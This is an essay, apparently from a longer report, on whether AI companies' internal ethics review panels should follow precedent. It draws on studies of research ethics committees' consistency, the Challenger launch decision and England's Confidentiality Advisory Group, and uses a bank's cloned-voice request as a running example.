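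Due process surely includes explaining to an applicant why the previous applicant got a different answer, and Rosenfeld's standard of consistency already requires that explanation. But Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, was as troubled by wrongly consistent decisions as by arbitrarily inconsistent ones.

In 2015 Gary Allen, who wrote a research ethics manual for Griffith University in Australia, made a blunter attack in *The seductive peril of precedent-based decision making*, a warning to ethics committees published by AHRECS. He argued that busy committees fall into the habit of relying on precedent without ever discussing it. Someone asks what the committee normally does about prize draws, or what it did the last time an application concerned research in China. Often an applicant has prompted the question by complaining that a similar study was approved.

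Allen found four faults in this habit:

- A decision should rest on the particular project, including its design, its participants and the skill of its researchers. Australia's national guidance consists of principles, and a committee that turns its old decisions into rules subverts it.
- Applicants may have no access to the precedents, so a decision that the committee thinks consistent can look arbitrary to them.
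- Committees that follow precedent are likely to be conservative and averse to risk.
- Researchers stop thinking about ethics for themselves and wait for the committee to tell them what is allowed.

The first two faults mainly affect precedents that nobody has written up properly. "Research in China", for example, is only a label, and secrecy is at least partly a choice, since a committee can publish summaries. Allen's own remedy is also closer to precedent than his title suggests. He wanted reviewers and research offices to write shared resource material on recurring problems, add good solutions as researchers found them, and invite applicants to explain why a different approach suited their project better. This material would have most of what makes a precedent usable, though past solutions would carry less weight.

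The fourth fault is more awkward for defenders of precedent, because they count predictability as a benefit. A product team that knows consent and notice got the bank's case through review may supply both and never ask who will be on the other end of the line. A form that makes the team describe how its case differs from the precedent might help, but teams can also learn to fill in forms without thinking.

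### When repeated approval makes a danger look normal

The best-known study of repeated approvals suggests that precedent can make reviewers too lenient, rather than too cautious as Allen expected. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) examines how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The designers had expected no damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but hot gas damaged them on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the shuttle to fly again. They then treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and began the next review from that assumption. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures,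 which makes the case more worrying for anyone designing a procedure.

A review body could do the same with cloned voices. The first panel approves a clone that a few callers mistake for a person. The next panel sees slightly more confusion but no complaints, and approves. By the tenth request, the panel may accept a level of confusion that the first panel would have rejected, even though each step looked small.

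Both predictions can be right. An ethics committee may face a scandal if it wrongly approves a study, but it rarely hears about one it wrongly refused. In a company, a refusal costs revenue that a sales team can estimate. If precedent entrenches whatever bias the early decisions had, it would make ethics committees stricter and companies laxer.

Defenders of precedent can partly answer this by saying that an approval covers only the facts on file. If the first panel recorded how many callers were confused, a later panel can compare its own case with that figure instead of with the most recent approval. Schaefer and colleagues also wanted institutions to check that past judgements were ethically justifiable before using them as guides, and to review their practice periodically. But NASA had records and formal reviews, so good records are evidently not enough. A company would probably also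 need to let some approvals expire, so that a panel has to justify the risk again from the beginning, a task for which fresh judgement is the better method.

### Distrust of internal review

All of these arguments assume a review body that is trying to decide well and is free to do so. Critics who distrust internal review point to the company's control over it. In a public legal system, a legislature writes the statutes, courts decide the cases, anyone can read the judgments, and the loser can often appeal. A company writes its own principles, appoints the reviewers, makes the decision and keeps the file, and it can later rewrite the principles, replace the reviewers or restrict access to the file. If senior executives want to approve something that a panel refused last year, the only people who know about the refusal work for them.

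The problem is worse because sales teams attend the review and can cite old approvals, while the customers who will receive the calls aren't there to cite the refusal that would have protected them. Reviewers can cite it for them, but they also work for the company.

Schuett and colleagues gave examples of how easily a company can change the terms of its internal reviews. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. A change like that can alter the answer in every close case without anyone overruling a precedent. Google had also set up an external advisory council on AI, then shut it down a week after announcing it because of objections to some of the members. They also mentioned the charge of "ethics washing", the use of ethical principles mainly for public relations. A company could use a thick file of reasoned decisions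 for the same purpose.

Their proposals would move some control to an ethics board, which a company could set up as a separate legal entity, with a contract governing the relationship. The board could interpret the company's principles in particular cases, such as whether releasing an easily misused model is "socially beneficial", and could perhaps veto or delay a release. Schuett and colleagues thought the board's interpretations would reduce risk more if they were binding and if the principles were public, since outsiders could then hold the company to them.

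An ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to do anything, and part-time members may lack the time for serious reviews. Other teams might also assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch what they miss.

The case for distrust is stronger still for internal deployment, in which a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation, for example to automate its research. Without a launch, outsiders may not learn that the company had anything to decide. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They wrote that governance of such uses of the most advanced systems "appears absent", but acknowledged how little the public knows about them.

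Stix and colleagues recommended two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise these decisions and enforce the company's policies. They also wanted companies to say who may use a system internally and on what conditions. Companies would share information about a system's capabilities, test results and safeguards with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before internal use began. Stix and colleagues found similar arrangements for sharing safety information in industries that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides.

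The company can abolish any board it creates, so the new bodies alone would not satisfy a determined sceptic. Sharing records with a government agency goes further, because the company can't quietly alter the agency's copy.

Defenders of precedent can reply that an outside overseer needs something to check decisions against. When a company that decides ad hoc refuses one request and approves a similar one, an auditor can report only that the answers differ. If the company follows precedent, the auditor can also check whether the second panel followed the first decision, distinguished it or openly overruled it, and can report a panel that did none of these. Precedent can also restrain ordinary panels even when it can't restrain the executives above them.

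The sceptics still seem right that a file nobody outside the company ever sees will not stop its leaders from abandoning a decision they regret. That is a reason to give an independent body access to the file rather than to stop keeping one.

### Five factual questions

Some of the disagreement between these views and the case for precedent is about values, such as how much equal treatment matters when the earlier answer was poor. Much of the rest depends on checkable facts.

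1. Are decisions consistent now? If separate panels already give the same file the same answer for the same reasons, precedent would add paperwork and little else. If they scatter widely, the inconsistency that Friesen and colleagues accept is expensive, and both rules and precedent look better.
2. Can reviewers record decisions in a form that later reviewers can use? Precedent needs the facts and reasons to survive on paper. If what persuaded a panel was mostly a matter of tone and shared experience, the next panel will be judging afresh whatever its procedures call for.
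3. Does a formal precedent rule bind anyone? The sceptics expect an organisation to follow its old decisions when they are convenient and to forget the others. A body that openly followed decisions it disliked would count against them.
4. Do written thresholds settle cases by themselves? If reviewers can apply them without much argument, Moore and Donnelly's approach would work for companies and precedent would be largely unnecessary. If reviewers keep having to interpret them, those interpretations will need to be consistent too.
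5. Can reviewers tell when a case is new? A panel that takes a new danger for a familiar one will approve it on the strength of an old decision, as NASA's reviewers did. A panel that finds something new in every request will never follow a precedent at all.

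## Whether committees treat like cases alike

The most direct way to test whether reviewers are already consistent is to send several committees the same application. If their answers differ, the cause must lie in the committees or in their dealings with the applicant, because the case is identical. Researchers have done this with committees that review medical research and animal experiments. All the results in this section come from those comparable bodies, not from AI companies.

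### One trial, twelve committees

Premature babies often need blood transfusions, and doctors disagree about whether to keep feeding them milk in the hours around a transfusion. Some fear that feeding raises the risk of a gut disease that kills about a third of the babies who get it, while others think stopping is more dangerous. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, designed a trial to settle the question, in which a computer would assign each of about 4,500 babies to one practice or the other. Before seeking approval to run it, they tested the reviewers by sending identical applications to 12 UK research ethics committees, whose members did not know that other committees were reviewing the same trial.

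The application had four features meant to make the trial cheaper and recruitment easier. The researchers would take all their data from the babies' existing electronic records. Parents would get a short, two-page information sheet, with a statement that babies outside the trial might face more risk than babies in it. Staff would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents objected, which is called opt-out consent.

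Nine committees approved the trial after changes and three rejected it. None objected to the use of electronic records. Ten objected to the sentence about risk outside the trial, but those that went on to approve the trial all accepted a milder version. The outcome depended on opt-out consent. Gale and colleagues reported that nine committees raised concerns about it, although their table of responses shows eight. Those responses ranged from asking for a form that parents could keep to rejecting opt-out consent altogether.

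One way to measure a nine-to-three split is to calculate how often two of the committees, picked at random, would agree. Twelve committees make 66 pairs. Both committees approved in 36 of those pairs, both rejected in three, and they disagreed in the other 27, so the committees agreed in 39 pairs, or 59%.

Local differences can't justify this split, since in the UK a single committee's approval covers every hospital in a trial, so all 12 committees were considering the same babies. Friesen and colleagues would accept some variation to preserve committees' discretion, but variation also favours applicants who persist. Gale and colleagues advised researchers who think a rejection is unjustified to defend their design in writing, citing precedent, and, if that fails, to apply to another committee, as national guidance allows. If each committee independently has a three-in-four chance of approving,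 an applicant who can try twice has a 94% chance of success (1 − 0.25²). A company's sales team would gain the same advantage if it could take a refused request to a second panel, unless that panel had to start from the first panel's refusal.

The 12 committees were not a random sample. The Health Research Authority, which oversees such committees, invited 88, and only 27 agreed. The other 61 gave no reasons. Committees that volunteer may be more confident in their procedures than the rest, in which case a full sample would probably have disagreed more, but this is a guess. The chairs also knew that they would receive a duplicate application, though not which one it would be. Finally, the test used a single trial with several features that reviewers might question, so it is weak evidence of how often committees disagree over routine work.

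### The same answer for different reasons

The three committees that rejected the trial did so on different grounds. One accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies but not in this one, partly because parents might take it as a sign that the trial carried no risk. Another held that the researchers should ask for consent because they had the opportunity. The third called opt-out consent "recruitment without consent".

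These grounds would lead to different answers in a trial of emergency treatments that staff must start before they can reach a parent. The committee that objected because the researchers could have asked parents would no longer have that objection, but the committee that did not recognise opt-out consent would still object.

The objections to the sentence about risk varied in the same way. One committee thought the sentence could be coercive. Another called it disingenuous, because evidence-based care means care that fits the current evidence. A third said that taking part had no real benefits, so mentioning any might be undue persuasion. If later research proved that babies in trials do better, the third objection would no longer hold, though the first still might.

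Two committees made opposite complaints about the information sheet. One wanted it rewritten to follow national guidance and cover everything relevant, while the other found its two pages too long and complex. Both accepted the sheet once the researchers had explained it.

Some of the disagreement over outcomes may come from conversations like these. One committee first said the opt-out plan did not seem ethical, then approved it after seeing data in its favour. The committee that spoke of recruitment without consent rejected the trial without asking for a written reply, so the researchers never sent it the same defence. A company that compares two panels should therefore check what each learned from the product team after its review began.

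### Counting shared concerns

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, tried to quantify how far committees share the same concerns. They analysed two "Shared Ethical Debates", exercises in which the Health Research Authority sends a real, previously decided application to around 20 committees and compares their minutes. One application proposed to test Chinese herbal medicine against recurrent urinary infections. The other concerned a box meant to make it safer for newborns to sleep beside their parents. They also analysed the committee minutes from the feeding trial.

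They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes, such as the limits of confidentiality or the use of vouchers as an incentive. A theme that more than half the committees discussed was a "top theme", though their lists also include a few that exactly half discussed. Each committee then received a score:

consistency score = top themes the committee raised ÷ all themes it raised

One committee that reviewed the feeding trial raised ten themes, six of which were top themes, so it scored 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60, the highest score in the three exercises. Two committees in the herbal medicine exercise tied for the lowest score, 0.14. Each raised 35 themes, of which only five were top themes.

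The table gives the average scores and the share of committee pairs that reached the same decision, calculated in the same way as for the feeding trial. A provisional decision means that the committee wanted answers or changes before deciding.

| Application | Committees | Average consistency score | Decisions | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 0.23 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
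| Sleep box | 20 | 0.35 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Feeding trial | 12 | 0.32 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 59% |

On average, then, at least 65% of the themes a committee raised were ones that most other committees did not mention. Many of these were minor. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 themes concerned the information sheet for participants, and only four of those came from more than a third of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe suspected that many such comments reflected the preferences of a committee or even of one member. But some differences were more substantial. The committees interpreted the word "storage" in Britain's Human Tissue Act differently, even though they were applying the same law.

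Trace and Kolstoe say that earlier studies mostly found committees fairly consistent in their decisions but inconsistent in their reasons. In these exercises the decisions varied too, and the minutes contained no clear explanation of why similar discussions ended differently.

The score measures what committees paid attention to, not what they concluded. Trace and Kolstoe did not separate favourable comments from critical ones. All 12 committees discussed opt-out consent in the feeding trial, so it counted as a shared theme even though it was the reason for the three rejections. A committee's score also falls if it notices something that others missed. A committee that raised six top themes and nothing else would score 1.00, but it would score 0.86 if it also spotted a fatal flaw that nobody else had seen. A company could use the score to find panels that differ from the others, but rewarding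 reviewers for a high score would be a mistake.

Members knew that the two debates were exercises. Some committees seem to have overcompensated by raising many points, while others raised surprisingly few. Members also could not question the researchers, which had helped turn doubts into approvals in the feeding trial. The decisions in the first two rows of the table probably differ more than they would have in a real review.

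### Panels under one roof

The English committees answer to a common authority but sit separately. A company's panels share an employer and a set of principles, so they should find it easier to agree. Severance Hospital in Seoul is a closer comparison, because its several ethics panels work under the same regulations and procedures. The preprint *The Blind Review* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital tested them. Staff took a protocol that one panel had already decided and sent it to the other panels without telling the members that it was a test. They did this with three protocols in 2010, when the exercise covered four panels, and with five between 2014 and 2018, when it covered seven.

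Noh and colleagues also counted matching pairs. The panels agreed in 0.444 of pairs in 2010 and 0.479 in the later period, a rise the researchers linked to the panels' growing experience. The figures can't support that explanation. Three protocols before four panels make only 18 pairs, so 0.444 would mean that eight matched. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.167 to 1.000 for 2010 and 0.271 to 0.708 for the later period, are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change.

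The hospital's agreement rate of less than half can't fairly be compared with the English results, most of which look better. Its panels could approve a protocol, approve it with modifications, defer it, disapprove it or put it off for lack of time, so two panels that both wanted a study to go ahead would count as disagreeing if only one asked for small changes. Staff had also looked for protocols on subjects where guidance was unfinished, including a study of AI software, and routine protocols would probably have produced more agreement.

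The hospital also checked the quality of the reviews. For each protocol, staff listed six points that the panel should discuss, such as the balance of risk and benefit, and marked each out of ten. Panels that included an expert averaged 28.1 marks out of 60 and the others 25.2, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.93). Average marks rose slightly with the members' experience, from 25.0 to 27.3. Noh and colleagues called this difference significant, but its p-value was 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The low marks are more informative than these differences. Staff chose the six points, so the marks partly reflect their opinions, but even the best group earned less than half the available marks, and two panels can agree simply because both have overlooked the same problem.

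### Agreement that chance would produce

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001), which drew a random sample of 50 American committees that review experiments on animals. Each committee submitted three protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again. The second decisions were statistically unrelated to the first. In most cases where one committee disapproved a protocol, the other approved it. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, quotes the experiment's finding that agreement was no better than chance whether or not the procedures were painful or fatal to the animals.

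Two committees' decisions can be unrelated and still match most of the time if both committees approve most requests. Suppose two company panels review the same 100 requests and each approves 90. If each panel picked its ten refusals by a separate lottery, both would approve about 81 of the requests (0.9 × 0.9) and both would refuse about one (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree on about 82% of the requests only because each refuses so few.

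Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two panels always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The lottery panels have a kappa of (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0. The table compares them with two other imaginary pairs.

| Pair of panels | Both approve | Both refuse | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa |
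|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each approves 90, by lottery | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% | 0 |
| Each approves 90, with some shared judgement | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Each approves 98 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |

Raw agreement is nearly the same for the first two pairs, although the second pair agrees on half of its refusals and the first on almost none. Kappa can also mislead. The panels in the third pair agree on 96 of 100 requests, but chance alone would produce slightly more agreement, so their kappa is just below zero. If nearly every request did deserve approval, the panels would be doing their job despite the low kappa.

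The animal committees may have been in a similar position. They had approved 98% of their own protocols, according to *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012), a critical study with a co-author from the animal rights group PETA. On 150 protocols that leaves about three refusals, too few to show much of a relationship with the second committees' decisions. After a study of top-quality grant proposals found that reviewers' agreement had a reliability of zero, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, similarly cautioned that reviewers have little real difference to detect when all the proposals are good.

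Reviewers on the animal committees also rated several aspects of each protocol, and according to Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, they disagreed significantly on every aspect but one. A shortage of refusals can't easily explain disagreement about, say, the quality of a research design, but poor paperwork might explain some of it. Plous and Herzog reported that reviewers found 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Two committees that have to guess what a researcher intends will often guess differently, as would two panels reading a vague request from a sales team.

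The exception was the amount of pain the animals could expect, which was also the only aspect for which reviewers had detailed criteria. This is some evidence that written criteria make reviewers agree, though pain may simply be easier to rate than scientific value. Varga describes a similar result from 1989, when Dresser, a law professor, sent four invented protocols to 32 American committees. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should do more to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the work justified using animals at all. Two panels reviewing the bank's voice clone might likewise agree that callers need a notice but differ on whether the bank's reasons for wanting the clone are good enough.

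The second committees were also harsher than the first. Plous and Herzog accepted that this might explain part, but not all, of their result, according to *Reports and comments* (2001), in the journal *Animal Welfare*. Hansen and colleagues gave the difference more weight, because the first committees were judging work from their own institutions and rated it much more favourably than outsiders did.

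### Testing one company's panels

A company's panels are in the same position as those first committees, since they review their own employer's products. If they share a lenient outlook, they will appear consistent in a test that compares them only with each other. The company would need to send some files to outside reviewers to notice the leniency.

Committees will probably also disagree more over new technology than over familiar requests. In a 2025 trade report, *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, Sara Huston, a research assistant professor at a Chicago children's hospital and Northwestern University, said that novel studies keep raising new questions and that "old guidelines are hard to fit into new questions". Reviewers of AI probably face new questions more often than medical committees do.

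In other respects, a company is better placed than the 12 British committees to decide consistently. The committees' members did not know that other committees had the same application, and nothing obliged them to reach a common answer. A company can ask every product team the same questions, refer disagreements to the central office and have the same member of staff sit in on every panel. These steps might remove much of the disagreement that came from unequal information, but probably less of the disagreement about whether a benefit justifies a risk.

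These experiments measured how far committees differ when none can see how another has decided the same application. The results suggest that there is a problem for precedent to solve, but the experiments did not test whether precedent would solve it. Gale and colleagues noted that the Health Research Authority had proposed a formal way to capture and share past decisions. They urged the authority to build a searchable collection of these decisions and to evaluate whether such measures worked.

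A company could run that evaluation more easily than a national authority could. If it handled 450 sensitive cases a year, as Microsoft does, and sent one in ten to a second panel, it would have 45 pairs of decisions to compare each year. It could give half of the second panels the file of similar earlier cases and withhold it from the rest. Panel members should not know which requests are duplicates, and the sample should include enough doubtful requests to produce some refusals. The comparison also has to cover conditions and reasons, because two panels that both approve the bank's clone still disagree if only one requires a notice to callers. Panels with the file might agree more often only because they copied its mistakes, so someone outside both groups would have to judge whether the shared answers were good.

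## Whether decisions can be recorded so that later reviewers can use them

To run that comparison, a company would first need a file of past cases that its panels could search and apply. Research ethics committees and a related advisory group have been trying to build such files for more than fifteen years. These attempts all come from medical research, not AI companies.

### Local precedents

Committees already follow their own past decisions, but mostly from memory. Laura Stark, who studies how IRBs make decisions, observed three of them. *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, the National Academies' summary of a workshop where she spoke, reports that members compared each new study with ones they had already decided and rarely applied broad rules such as the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with people.

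Stark called these remembered cases "local precedents" because they vary from one board to the next. Suppose two boards receive the same survey about students' drug use. One insists on a counsellor because it remembers a similar survey that left a participant distressed, while the other asks for nothing because the survey it remembers caused no trouble. Each board is consistent with its own past. On Stark's account, even two well-funded boards could disagree because they had seen different cases, whereas survey researchers usually blame such differences on uneven staffing, time and training.

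Unwritten rules seem to be common. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018), an article on how little IRBs disclose, cites an analysis of 32 research organisations by Dickert, Emanuel and Grady. All but one had rules of thumb about paying research participants, but only 12 had written policies.

Relying on members' memory of past decisions works badly whether members stay or leave. Stark said that boards with low turnover are likely to become set in their decisions and look for a narrower range of problems, while boards with high turnover are likely to treat similar studies differently over time. Boards may also apply an old case to a new research method it doesn't fit.

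An institutional review board (IRB) that relies on memory may not notice its own inconsistency. Andrew Hedrick, a senior IRB protocol analyst at Ohio State University, told the trade publisher Relias Media that staff usually learn of inconsistencies from researchers, who complain when the board asks for major changes that it did not request for a similar study. Boards therefore probably hear about it when they become stricter, but seldom when they become more lenient. A company's product teams would likewise have reason to complain only about stricter decisions.

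Stark wanted boards to keep their discretion, and described ways to share local precedents or limit the damage they do. A central board can review every study in a research network, so that one set of precedents covers all the sites, but local institutions remain legally accountable and are often reluctant to defer to it. Reviewers from the researcher's own discipline are less likely to apply a precedent from the wrong field, though personal politics may influence them. The easiest option is a repository of past decisions, since it leaves the review process as it is.

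### A hospital's decision bank

Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a hospital in Toronto, built one of the first such repositories to make its research ethics board's decisions quicker, more consistent and more accountable. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* (Bean, Henry and colleagues, 2010) described it as a "decision bank", a formal way of recording the board's decisions. The hospital filed them under general themes such as consent, study design and privacy.

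With the software Rosenfeld proposed, staff would instead categorise each study by features such as its intervention, target condition, risk level and phase. Reviewers would then see one panel of past studies that used the same intervention and another of studies that addressed the same condition.

Each index would miss cases that the other finds. Suppose a publisher wants a chatbot that writes in the style of a dead novelist, trained on her private letters. The bank's voice clone is relevant because both products imitate a real person. A search by product would miss it, because the chatbot has no voice, but a search under "consent" would find it. At a large company, that search might also return hundreds of cases about customer data, so reviewers need both kinds of tag.

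Bean and colleagues wrote while the hospital was still introducing the bank, so their account can't show whether it made decisions more consistent. Outsiders can't check this either, because only people inside the institution can use the bank. The University of Otago in New Zealand houses a public archive, the Ethics Application Repository. Stark thought public archives would let researchers show a nervous board that other boards had already approved a new method.

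Public archives depend on donations, however, and researchers hesitate to share current protocols for fear that others will take their ideas. Stark suggested collecting completed projects instead, although these go out of date sooner. A company already holds every request its teams submit, so it would face this reluctance to share only if it tried to pool decisions with other companies.

### Why summaries written afterwards fell short

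The most systematic attempt to work out what a reusable record should contain was a pilot by Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*. It was a project of AEREO, a consortium that studies whether research ethics oversight works. The team took past IRB decisions on comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments already in use, and tried several ways of summarising them. They judged the summaries by four criteria, which are easy to apply to the bank's voice clone:

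- **Comprehensive.** The summary covers the fraud risk and the confused callers as well as the actor's consent.
- **Valid.** It gives the panel's actual reasons, rather than reasons that someone later found plausible.
- **Searchable.** The insurer's panel can find it without knowing that a bank was involved.
- **Efficient.** Staff can write it without spending hours on each case.

No method met all four criteria, and Seykora and colleagues found the work more challenging than they had expected. The criteria conflict, since a fuller summary takes longer to write, while a short label is easy to search but leaves out the reasons. Old decisions are even harder to summarise, because whoever writes the summary must reconstruct the reasoning from minutes that may be as bare as those Rosenfeld described. Even after hours of careful reading, they might still have to guess why the board asked for a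 change.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, who co-chairs AEREO and worked on the pilot, told Relias Media that the team had learned it needed to support boards in writing summaries "in real time as protocols are reviewed". At that point, the people who know the reasons for a decision are still present. For a company with 450 sensitive cases a year, an extra half hour on each would take 225 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. A large company could spare that time, but the extra half hour would be harder to justify for each of the thousands of routine product reviews.

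A company's lawyers may object to written reasons more than its accountants do, because those reasons can become evidence in a lawsuit. Some American courts have protected IRB records from disclosure in litigation, and *Opening Closed Doors* notes that lawsuits over research are relatively infrequent. Companies probably face more legal risk than IRBs, since a customer who lost money to a cloned voice could use a record showing that the review panel had foreseen the harm.

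The AEREO team planned to test next whether boards could write summaries during review. AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) listed this follow-up, a "decision summary bank", as still in progress in the autumn of 2026, including research into what helps or hinders it at each site. AEREO's *Publications and Completed Projects* includes no later paper on precedent, so the pilot's main recommendation still has no published test five years later.

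Joel Seah, who works on the follow-up, said in an interview with SPIRIT, in *Chat-IRB?*, that he prefers "decision summary" to "precedent" because he worried that "precedent" might suggest boards must follow old decisions strictly. He thought they should be free to depart from those decisions for good reasons and to disregard mistakes. He also wanted institutions to audit their summaries periodically for bias and to flag any biased ones they keep. These precautions are sensible, but the summaries still need some weight to make decisions predictable.

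### The Confidentiality Advisory Group

The Confidentiality Advisory Group in England and Wales, the medical-records group that Schaefer and colleagues held up as a model, has gone further and built precedent into its routine procedure. Researchers sometimes need confidential patient records when they cannot practicably ask every patient for consent, for instance because many have died. The law allows records to be used without consent in limited circumstances. The group advises the Health Research Authority on whether to permit this for research, and the health secretary on other uses.

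Applications go either to the full group or along a shorter "precedent set" pathway, which works as follows.

1. The full group discusses a situation that comes up often and works out standard advice on it. The situation becomes a numbered category.
2. An applicant whose project fits a category follows the advice for it. Category 1, for example, covers researchers who want to search records for suitable patients and invite them to take part. They should limit their access to the records, give patients a way to opt out beforehand, and send no more than one reminder letter.
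3. Staff or reviewers check the application against a list of seven exclusions. Any one of them sends the case to a full meeting.
4. A small sub-committee reviews whatever remains.
5. The Health Research Authority publishes the minutes.

The Health Research Authority lists 13 categories. It has discontinued two of them, one for cleaning up data from historical studies and another for access to national mortality, cancer or GP data. Both keep their numbers on the list, which should prevent confusion when someone reads old minutes. But the list doesn't include the reasons for dropping them, so a later reviewer can't tell whether the advice was wrong or just no longer needed.

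The exclusions cover:

- information about possible abuse, social care data, or people in prison
- free text, such as doctors' notes, with two narrow exceptions
- a new national database, or one whose size or security makes it riskier
- the collection of future data without any plan to seek consent
- fertility-treatment records, genetic information or non-health data
- transfers outside the European Economic Area, or to organisations with commercial purposes
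- requests for indefinite access without a plan for ending it

Most of these concern how much damage a mistake could do, so an applicant can't avoid full review just by showing that the group has approved something similar. A company could likewise exclude any request involving children or debt collection from its shorter route, even if it had already approved many cloned voices.

One category shows how reviewers can apply precedent to products that change after approval. Contractors run regular patient surveys for England's care regulator, and the group has approved their method in principle. For each new survey, the contractor points out what has changed. The sub-committee considers small changes, and the full group considers any significant change to data security or to where the data go. A company could review a new version of an approved voice clone the same way. The main difficulty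 would be deciding which changes to a model are significant, since a small software update may alter its behaviour a great deal.

### What the published minutes contain

The Health Research Authority's *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2023) record the pathway in use in June 2023, when five members divided four new applications among themselves and reviewed them by correspondence. Three members considered each application. An alternate vice-chair took part in all four reviews, which presumably helped keep the answers consistent.

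One application covered about 52,500 pregnant patients at three London hospital trusts. The researchers wanted to know whether unplanned pregnancies led to worse outcomes. The members provisionally supported the study but asked for a way for patients to opt out. They also wanted the hospitals to convert postcodes into a measure of local deprivation before sending the data, so that less identifying information would leave the hospitals.

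Another case concerned 120 patients with rare antibodies, for whom the blood service could find only the "least incompatible" blood. The applicants argued that it would be hard to consult a patient group about using the records without consent because so few people were affected. The members refused to support the study without such consultation, but said that a more general group, such as trauma survivors, would do because anyone might suddenly need a transfusion.

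That reasoning could help the next researcher who studies a rare condition. The minutes record the facts and the members' views under fixed headings, such as public interest, alternatives to using identifiable data, and the plan for ending access. This meets the first two requirements for a usable precedent far better than a one-line approval would. But the minutes of these two cases give no category number and cite no earlier decision. The sub-committee may have had past cases in mind, but an outsider can't see which ones or check whether it treated them alike.

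Later panels in this system are guided by the category, with its description, conditions and exclusions, so the system is closer to a set of rules drawn from cases than to Horty's reason model. The insight about trauma survivors will bind later panels only if someone adds it to the standard advice. The advice on deceased patients already contains a similar idea, that researchers should consult living patients with a similar condition.

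Rules written this way partly address Schauer's worry about unrepresentative cases, because the group writes a category only for a situation it has met often. But this makes unusual decisions, for which precedent may be most valuable, the least likely to produce a category.

### A saving of three days

The Health Research Authority created the pathway to give applicants with familiar issues a quicker answer. Its *Number of applications receiving a final outcome from Confidentiality Advisory Group* (2026) gives the number for each route, and its *Confidentiality Advisory Group* (2026) gives the times.

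| | Full review | Precedent pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Research applications decided in 2018 | 56 | 30 |
| Research applications decided in 2025 | 51 | 51 |
| Target for a final outcome | 60 days | 30 days |
| Median for research, October to December 2025 | 26 days | 23 days |
| Median for other uses, October to December 2025 | 21 days | 19 days |

The pathway handled 35% of research applications in 2018 and half of them in 2025, although the number it handled fell to 29 in 2023 before rising again. The group's work evidently repeats enough for precedent to matter. Going by the targets, precedent should save a month, but the median saving for research was three days.

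Even those three days may not be due to precedent. Applications on the shorter pathway have passed seven exclusions, so they should be easier and might have been quicker under any procedure. The figures also come from a single quarter. Each pathway had 51 research applications in a year, or about 13 in a typical quarter, so a few slow cases could shift the median by several days.

The full group is also much faster than its target requires, so the pathway can save little time. The group may be faster partly because the pathway takes familiar cases off its agenda, and comparing the two routes' times would not show that benefit. The medians also don't include reviewers' hours. If a full meeting has a dozen members and the sub-committee has three, nine fewer people have to read the file for each case on the pathway.

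Much of the wait probably has little to do with deliberation. In the two June 2023 cases, the members gave provisional support and asked for further documents, including evidence of a patient consultation that had not yet taken place. An applicant could learn from a precedent that a consultation is needed, but would still have to hold it. A company's voice-clone reviews might likewise be delayed mostly by waiting for a customer's consent forms or a security test. The company should measure how long each step takes before promising product teams that precedent will speed up reviews.

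None of these figures measures consistency, which is the stronger reason for keeping precedents. The Health Research Authority could measure it by sending the same few applications to two sub-committees with different members, as it has done with ordinary ethics committees.

### People who judge with past cases in view

As far as the research described here shows, no published experiment has compared ethics committees that were given a file of precedents with committees that weren't. The closest controlled test is in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), which examined whether people judge online comments better when they work from past decisions or from written rules.

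In the study, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, from two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. Participants in the rules condition saw the relevant guidelines, while those in the cases condition saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes and marked each as a precedent or not applicable. The system then took its answer from those marked as precedents.

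Working from cases made answers significantly more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. An answer was accurate if it matched the decision or rating that the community or group had given. The exception was a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suspected that cases helped less there because its moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguity.

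Participants in the cases condition also gave a final answer that did not have to follow the precedents they had picked. In the four communities where precedent had helped, these free answers were not significantly more accurate than answers based on rules. Participants could apparently recognise a relevant case and then decide against it. The pattern reversed in the remaining community, where free answers were 20 points more accurate than answers based on rules.

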